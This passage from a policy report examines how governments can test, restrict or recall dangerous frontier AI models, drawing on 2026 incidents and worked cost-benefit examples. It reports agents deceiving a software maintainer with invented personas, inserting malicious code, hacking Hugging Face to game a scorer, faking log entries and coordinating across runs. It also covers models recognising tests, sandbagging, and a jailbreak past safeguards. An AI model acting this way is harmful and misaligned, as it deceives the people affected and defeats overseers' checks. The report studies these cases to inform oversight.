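If *p* is 30%, the chance of a break-in is 83%. If *p* is 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still 30%. If a 30% chance is enough to justify a warning, the agency does not need more attempts.

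Small samples also make it hard to detect change. The newer version finished The Last Ones six times, and the older version finished it three times. If both had the same chance of finishing, nine successes would split at least this unevenly in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower for the first time, but ten attempts on The Last Ones are too few to establish that.

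The most tempting mistake is to read "0 in 10" as "cannot". If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible makes this chance 5%, so

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten failures, this gives 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26%. A model that succeeds in one of every four attempts on average would fail ten times in a row a little more than 5% of the time. This limit is one-sided because only the upper end of the rate is in question. For larger samples, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation. The table also shows how much compute each sample would take at UK AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

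| Attempts, all failures | Highest rate still plausible | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 billion |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 billion |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 billion |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 billion |

Attempts can run in parallel, so a larger sample mostly requires more computing power rather than more days. The agency should choose the row before the test starts. If it would tolerate a success rate of no more than 5%, it should ask for about 60 attempts, because ten failed attempts are too few to rule out a higher rate.

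### The 122 runs of July 2026

These calculations assume that attempts do not influence each other. UK AISI ran a test in July in which attempts did influence each other. The test itself also harmed the institute's reputation as a safe place to run tests.

Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, to compare one of its simulated networks with a new one. It gave the agents open internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its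 earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the first unsanctioned actions could have been up to three days old, because nobody was watching the tests live.

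| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | See below |

If the 44 runs were split evenly among the five other models, each model had about nine. Nine runs without the problem are still consistent with it occurring in up to 28% of runs, so the test does not rule out the problem in any of these models.

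The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Perhaps two or three of the nine Mythos 5 runs, or more, would have gone wrong without help from an earlier one. An agency that receives such numbers should ask whether agents in one run could see traces of another before it calculates anything from them.

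AISI also cautions that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The institute could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was a fictional test.

UK AISI has since promised to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that every task has a legitimate solution. An agency that asks for a test of dangerous behaviour should require these precautions of any tester, because the test may produce that behaviour. The institute had in effect become one of the organizations that file safety reports, and it handled its conflict of interest the right way by publishing the incident itself and saying it wanted METR to review it.

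### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood carried out a joint investigation. No government commissioned it. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

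The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen this way tends to leave out agents that joined in the cheating without touching Hugging Face. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen only because the agent had used a particular message board. METR says the later visits led to large revisions of the report. A government that asks for transcripts should therefore write the selection rule itself and expect the first version of any such report to change.

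The final sample contained around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. To check how complete the sample was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. Checking only 100 works well because, if all of them can be traced, the share from missing agents is probably below 3%, by the same formula as before. The investigators concluded that the agents in the sample were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But many transcripts had parts missing, so the sample held only a little over 90% of what agents did there.

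Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The AI analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied. Human spot checks caught some of these problems. A government could reduce the risk by having a different developer's model repeat the analysis, if the company that holds the data agrees to send it to that developer.

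The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible safety measure, but it meant nobody could check whether the model would do the same thing again. When an agency asks a company to preserve a model, it should also ask how a tester could later run it with safeguards in place.

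Even so, the investigation changed the account of what had happened. OpenAI had said the agents were looking for answers to their test problems. According to METR, they had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. An official relying on OpenAI's description would ask for better security around the answers, but if METR is right, the logs need protection too.

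The scope was narrow, and OpenAI did much to set it. The company chose the dates and added one of the seven questions. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, so a government cannot learn from the report whether it was safe to resume testing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although the investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

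METR has also proposed a fuller investigation, in which investigators would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects one to take weeks or months. For an urgent report, an agency should commission the short version first, supply its own list of questions, and require the developer, in the contract, to provide access for a longer investigation.

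### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability. When a tester does it badly, with vague instructions, missing tools or too small a budget, the model scores below that ability. A low score from such a test is weaker evidence about the model's capabilities than a high score, which is hard to get by accident.

A score that is still rising when the token budget runs out is one sign of weak elicitation. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A determined attacker might pay for more. The tester should run the same test at several budgets and report the score at each. If the scores level off well before the limit, the limit probably did not hold the model back. If they don't, the agency should treat the final score as a minimum.

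Broken tasks have a similar effect. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was using in July, are impossible to solve in the intended way. Suppose 35% are impossible and a model solves 60% of the whole set. It has then solved 60 ÷ 65, or 92%, of the solvable tasks. Someone from the threatened field should attempt a sample of the failed tasks before the agency concludes that the model is mediocre. Impossible tasks can also push agents towards cheating, as they did in OpenAI's test, so a test with many of them measures behaviour under unusual pressure.

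A better prompt or a bigger budget does not help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Test environments have giveaways, such as invented company names, networks without any employees and problems with answers that are easy to score. A model that detects them may behave better than in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do worse if its training has led it to expect that a high score on a dangerous task brings restrictions. Conversely, an agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a character in an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, which is one possible reading of the July runs.

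No single check solves this. The tester can run pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look, and if the model behaves well only in the artificial version, the agency should rely on the result from the realistic one. The tester can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Fine-tuning on a few similar tasks can reveal deliberate underperformance, because a model that does much better after very little training probably already had the ability. Keeping the tasks and the scoring method unpublished also helps. The agents in the July break-in had read the ExploitGym paper and planned their cheating around their interpretation of it.

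### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the authorities can demand access to a model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the board of member state representatives. It can do so to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the developer's answers to an information request were insufficient. It can also use an evaluation to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground suits an urgent report better, because the AI Office does not first have to show that the company's written answers fell short.

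The Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to run the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API or other suitable technical means, and can also request the source code. In its request, it must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. A developer that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores an information request. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's own tests before it demands access.

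Article 92 does not mention fine-tuning, a version of the model without safeguards, or who pays for the computing power. "Other technical means" probably covers the first two, but a company that wants to delay could argue about each of them, so the request should list them and explain why the test needs them. The AI Office can demand the logs at the same time under Article 91. The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models matters more here, because a test is most useful before release.

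By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently sent only information requests and had not yet used Article 92.

### CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409

The United States relies on developers' consent to evaluate their models. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before public release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Meta is not among the five developers with agreements, although Tom's Hardware concludes from them that every major American developer now takes part.

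These agreements allow testing to begin quickly after a safety report because the company and CAISI have already settled confidentiality and access, though the company can still refuse a test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute defines CAISI's responsibilities, including its handling of these agreements, so a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

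Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, added a second track for cyber capabilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The departments had until August 1 to define that term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

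The order also asks for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. This period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out using the framework to create a licence or any other mandatory approval. This order also gives the NSA no power to hold a model back if it finds something alarming.

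Details of classified tests cannot have appeared in a model's training data, and the tests can include techniques that the government knows from its own operations. But outside researchers cannot check whether the tests are any good, and company engineers without clearances may not learn why their model crossed the threshold. The order permits sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate". At a minimum, the government should tell the developer which kind of task caused concern, so that the developer can try to fix the problem.

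The order covers only cyber capabilities. It provides no classified test for reports about a biological capability or a developer losing control of a model, so those are left to CAISI's agreements. The order also directs the Treasury to work with companies and infrastructure operators to set up a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws and decides which patches come first, so a tester whose model finds flaws in real products should have somewhere to send them.

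### Foreign institutes' access to American models

The US government has also tried to control which other governments test American models. UK AISI did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, telling a parliamentary committee's chair that no organization outside the United States had access to the model.

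Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, ITPro reports, citing Politico. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was not a legal ban, and UK AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier in September.

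On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute could again test leading models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* names Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one the institute was already testing. Narayan did not name the others, and it is unclear whether an American review still has to come first. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on such an arrangement to last.

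The American government has a fair reason to look first. An unreleased model may reveal flaws in American systems, and each additional tester makes a leak more likely. But if American testers went first and took 30 of the 35 days before the water-plant model's release, British testers would have only five. Testing at the same time would avoid this, and the two institutes could agree beforehand which fields each would cover.

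In July, before the September request, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on and leaves the United States no better prepared for a crisis. UK AISI's published results support the first point. Defenders in every country could learn from them what Mythos Preview could do to a weakly defended network, which they could not have learned from classified American tests.

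The October announcement concerned only the UK. The EU does not depend on such an arrangement in the same way, because Article 92 gives it a legal right to test models covered by the AI Act. If the White House asked a US company to withhold a model from the AI Office, the company would have to refuse the request or risk a fine, and a voluntary request would probably not excuse it.

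## Choosing a response

By this stage the agency usually has only a rough idea of how likely the danger is and how much harm it could do, but it still has to choose a response. The mildest is to record the report and keep watching, and the strongest is to withdraw a model that people already use.

### The options and who can order them

Recording the finding and watching for developments is a suitable response when other public models already show the same problem. The record should name an event that will reopen the case, such as a release date or a second report, because otherwise nobody will look at it again.

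A warning helps defenders protect themselves without restricting the model's users. But attackers can read it too, and the owner of a private water plant can ignore it. CISA can also issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. The June 2 executive order requires CISA to issue directives to speed up those agencies' cyber defence, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

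Early access gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it, so they can find flaws in their own systems. The government and the developer can agree on safeguards, such as a filter, identity checks or closer monitoring. A restriction limits who may use the model, from where, or for what. A halt stops a release or a training run, and a recall takes a released model out of service.

| Response | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Speed | Can the government reverse it? |
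|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and watch | Any agency | AI Office | UK AISI or the NCSC | Same day | Yes |
| Warn defenders | CISA and other agencies | ENISA and national cyber teams | NCSC | Hours to days | No |
| Early access for defenders | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Days to weeks | Access can end, but users keep what they learned |
| Agree safeguards | By agreement | By agreement; the Commission can make commitments binding | By agreement | Days to weeks | Yes |
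| Restrict access | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commission, under Article 93 | Ministers, through narrower export controls | Hours in the US; probably weeks or more in the EU | Yes, though lost customers may not return |
| Halt deployment or training | No clear general power | Deployment under Article 93; no express power over training | Only emergency regulations | Hours if the developer agrees; otherwise weeks or months | Yes |
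| Recall | No clear general power | Commission, under Article 93 | Only emergency regulations | Hours for a model on the developer's servers | Yes, but a recall does not work once the weights are public |

The European Union has the clearest law. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce an EU-wide risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

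Under the article, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, such as a filter, only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recalls has no such condition, so read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall without an evaluation. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a filter, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The power also covers only the EU market, so a company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, where an attacker could use it against a European target.

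No American statute gives an agency general authority to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and the FTC can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice. In 2021 the FTC used a settlement to make Everalbum, a photo app company, delete models it had trained on users' photos. That case was about how the company had obtained the photos, so it would be a poor guide to handling a model that attacks water plants. California can fine a developer under SB 53, but the act does not let the state block a release.

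The British government has even less legal power to act. UK AISI tests models by agreement and cannot order developers to do anything. Export controls deal mainly with military goods and weapons programmes, though they could cover some transfers by Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. If a catastrophe were imminent, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These lapse after 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

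Developers can stop a training run without losing much work, because they save copies of the model during training and can resume from the last one. But that copy still works, so an order to stop training should also cover the company's own use of the model. Otherwise, staff and agents could keep using the version that caused the concern.

### When the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone within hours. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte. Copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few are enough to run it.

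Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. Even before release, deletion is hard to prove because nobody can show that no hidden copy exists. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting frontier AI. The paper's wider plan for a halt is contentious, but the point about copying does not depend on it.

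Once a model's weights are public, a government can still ask hosting sites to take them down, which stops casual users and delays others a little. It can also ask cloud companies to look for customers who run the model for attacks. Its main remaining option is to warn defenders and help them patch their systems. A filter agreed with the developer now gives little protection, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter or train its refusals away. If the developer of the water-plant model planned to publish the weights in five weeks, the agency would have five weeks in which restrictions could work.

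### A worked decision

Some of these choices are easier with numbers, even rough ones. In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in harm if the government does nothing. A restriction would avert 60% of that harm and cost the developer and its customers $200 million.

If *p* is the probability of harm, *L* the loss, *e* the share that the restriction averts and *c* its cost, the average gain from restricting is

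p × e × L − c = 0.05 × 0.6 × $10 billion − $200 million = $100 million.

The break-even probability, at which restricting neither gains nor loses, is

c ÷ (e × L) = $200 million ÷ $6 billion = 3.3%.

The second figure is more useful because officials only have to agree on whether the probability is above 3.3%, not on whether it is 5% or 8%.

The agency could also test the model first and restrict it only if the test finds a danger. Suppose the test catches 90% of real dangers and clears 80% of harmless cases. It then catches a real danger 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the time. Restricting the model averts $6 billion in losses each time, for an average benefit of $270 million. The test also raises a false alarm 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time, so the agency restricts the model in 4.5% + 19% = 23.5% of cases, at an average cost of $47 million across all cases. The net gain is $270 million − $47 million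 = $223 million, which is $123 million more than restricting at once. Testing first is worthwhile if the test and the wait together cost less than $123 million.

The test is worth so much because it can change the decision. After a positive result, the probability of harm is 4.5 ÷ 23.5, or 19%. After a negative one, it is 0.5 ÷ 76.5, or 0.7%. One is well above the break-even point and the other well below it. When the agency is already nearly sure, the same test adds little:

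| Probability of harm | Gain from restricting now | Gain from testing first | What the test adds to the better choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$140 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| 3.3% | $0 | $135 million | $135 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $223 million | $123 million |
| 10% | $400 million | $486 million | $86 million |
| 20% | $1,000 million | $1,012 million | $12 million |

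The cost of waiting depends on when the harm would come. If the risk and the cost of the restriction are both spread evenly over 100 days, a 14-day test gives up 14% of $223 million, or $31 million. Adding the $5 million cost of the test brings the total to $36 million, so the agency should test. If half of the expected harm would fall in the first week, even a one-week test would give up more than $130 million, so the agency should restrict at once.

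The agency can also restrict the model while the test runs. Doing so for 14 of the 100 days adds 14% of the $100 million gain from restricting, or $14 million, to the gain from testing. A temporary restriction is the best choice in this example, but only because the agency can switch it on and off for free. If customers leave for good after two days without the model, most of the $200 million is lost at the start.

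### Objections to the calculation

The 5% is a guess. Looking for a break-even point reduces this problem but does not remove it, because experts' estimates can easily range from 1% to 40%, and the decision may then depend on how those estimates are pooled. The test's 90% and 80% are also guesses for a kind of model nobody has tested before.

A single figure for the loss hides the worst cases. If the example also includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the gain from restricting rises from $100 million to $700 million, and most of that gain comes from the catastrophe. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the gain is only $160 million. An AI office could not tell which of these two probabilities is right from the evidence available to it.

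Comparing average losses also counts a dollar lost by a software company the same as a dollar lost by a town without water. The developer and its customers bear the cost of a restriction, while the harm it is meant to prevent would fall on other people, who never agreed to take that risk, even if it is worth taking on average.

Such difficulties are the main argument for precaution, the idea that a government may act against a grave danger before it has proof. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that acting and not acting usually both carry risks, so a rule that forbids every serious risk would often forbid the precaution too. Restricting the water-plant model, for example,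 would also keep it from engineers who could use it to find their plants' flaws, and a foreign developer might release a similar model in six months.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule: people should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, would gain little they care about by taking the risk, and face a worst outcome that is realistic and unacceptable. The rule suits a two-week delay before a developer publishes the weights of the water-plant model, because the delay would do little harm and publication is permanent. It is a poor basis for switching off a model that hospitals already rely on, because the model's users would lose a great deal.

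This suggests that the agency can use the calculation for steps it can reverse, updating the calculation as evidence comes in, but that the developer should have to wait for the test before taking a step nobody can reverse. The arithmetic also supports waiting, since the $223 million gain from testing depends on the agency still being able to restrict the model when the result arrives.

Officials argue about the probability of harm but tend to assume that their response will work, so the most neglected number in the example is the 60% of harm that the restriction is expected to avert. If it averted only 30%, the restriction would lose $50 million on average.

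### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, part of the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX or warn its pilots. It chose to warn them, and on November 7 it issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add the procedure for stopping such a dive to their flight manuals but did not name MCAS.

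FAA staff then estimated, in a December 3 analysis, that there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years, if Boeing did not change the design. According to a later House committee investigation, the estimate assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

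The choice was less reckless than the estimate of 15 crashes suggests. That estimate assumed a much larger fleet than the few hundred aircraft airlines had in 2018, and officials expected the new software within months. By the FAA's numbers, a second crash before the software arrived was unlikely. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, which suggested a higher crash rate than the analysis did, although a single crash is weak evidence.

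On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. The crew had begun the directive's procedure by cutting power to the motor that MCAS was using, but the plane was flying too fast for them to bring the nose up by turning the control wheel by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States on March 13. American airlines could not fly it again until November 2020.

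The FAA's mistake was to overestimate how well the warning would work. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's tests of pilots' reactions had not simulated the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. In November 2018 the FAA could have tested a few unprepared crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. That would have cost far less than a grounding or a crash.

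An agency that warns water-plant owners about a model could assume that nearly all of them will disconnect the affected equipment, or it could telephone 20 of them a week later to check. If only eight have done so, the warning has averted far less harm than the agency planned for, and the agency should move to a stronger response. It should decide what result would trigger that move when it sends the warning, because officials who have chosen a mild response have a motive to believe it is working.

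### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Governments responded mildly to the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. No government is publicly known to have ordered restrictions on it. Anthropic itself limited access, offering the model only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. UK AISI tested the model and published its findings on what it could do.

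The US government worked on rules for later models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, describes ten weeks of work with the National Cyber Director's office, the Treasury, Commerce and others on the approach that became the June 2 order. That work therefore started about two weeks after the April 7 announcement of Mythos Preview, and the order came eight weeks after the announcement. Much of the order deals with defence, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists national security systems, military networks and civilian federal systems as priorities.

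Early access suits a dual-use capability like this one, but someone has to decide who gets it. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, object to leaving that choice to developers. They argue that no developer knows all the equipment that power companies, banks and telephone networks use, so some sectors may be left out, and that a company with access gains an advantage over a competitor without it. The employees want public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to those who misuse the model.

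Comcast would be a strong candidate under such rules, since the paper favours organizations whose failure would endanger security or the economy. The paper's argument still holds, because a small water company is unlikely to be on a developer's list of partners or to have staff who could use the model. Such a company would gain more if a larger organization ran the model on common water-plant software and sent out the patches.

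### Who suspended Claude Fable 5, and why

The response to Anthropic's next models was far harsher. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. By June 12, both were offline for all users.

The Commerce Department caused the suspension with a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic chose to disable both models for all users because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality. The government never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it could have foreseen that result.

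The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence,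 and that the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that the letter gave no details of the concern.

Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic could have heard about the jailbreak, judged it minor and declined to withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak was minor, and switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, and the government could have checked the finding in a day by giving them the same code. There is no public evidence that it did so before sending the letter.

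Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners access to cyber weapons, the conservative choice was to stop access and settle the technical merits later. This is the temporary restriction from the worked example, which makes sense when the test is slow and the restriction causes little disruption. Here the test was quick, and the restriction placed a heavy burden on customers, who had to find every internal tool that might call the models automatically, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A request to block the technique within a few days would have been a milder first step, though if Sacks is right, the government had already tried something like it.

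Doubts about the government's motive made matters worse. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 order. This does not show that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, but a government cannot easily rule out that suspicion without publishing its evidence or criteria.

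### How the suspension ended

The US government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the outcome to a single new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the suspension is harder to justify, but CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment.

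The episode led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Multiplying the scores would be better than adding them, as Amazon's technique shows. A request to fix flaws in code takes little effort and is easy to think of, so it would probably score high on the last two criteria. But if weaker models give the same answer, it scores close to zero on the first, and the other scores hardly matter. A government could use the same four questions, but it should answer the first one itself, since developers have a strong incentive to say that other models can do the same.

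### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department acted fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The drawback is that those departments might have asked whether other models could do the same thing.

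Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis is shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the weights or source code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already applied.

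A foreign company can use a model's answers to train its own model, so the department could reply that access gives away some of the technology. That is a real problem, but the regulations do not treat possible access to technology as an export. A customer challenged the order in court on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

The R Street Institute objects that the order imposed the kind of mandatory approval that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier. This is a fair criticism of the policy but a weak legal argument. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes the clause that ruled it out, which says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement. The clause does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under other laws.

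Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want a statute that lets the government block dangerous models under published standards. This would clearly improve on the June letter. The statute should also let an agency impose a short emergency restriction, perhaps for 72 hours, while it runs the most decisive test. The restriction should end automatically unless the agency publishes a reason to extend it.

### Requests that companies follow anyway

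The administration took a softer approach to OpenAI, asking it in late June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to it while a government order was keeping a competitor's best models offline. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers." NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such oversight to become the long-term default.

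In August the White House presented the voluntary 30-day review that the June 2 order had called for, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the review from accounts by people familiar with it. Developers should submit a model only when it is close to launch. The model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees apparently have limited access to it. If that is right, the review addresses the danger of a company using a model internally before release, which most rules miss.

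Nolan also reports that the framework appears to leave out models with open weights. If so, the government would review models that a developer can still switch off after release, but not those that nobody can recall. Including open-weight models might have little effect on Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them anyway. But an American company that plans to publish weights should have the strongest reason to wait 30 days.

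### The White House accord of September 29

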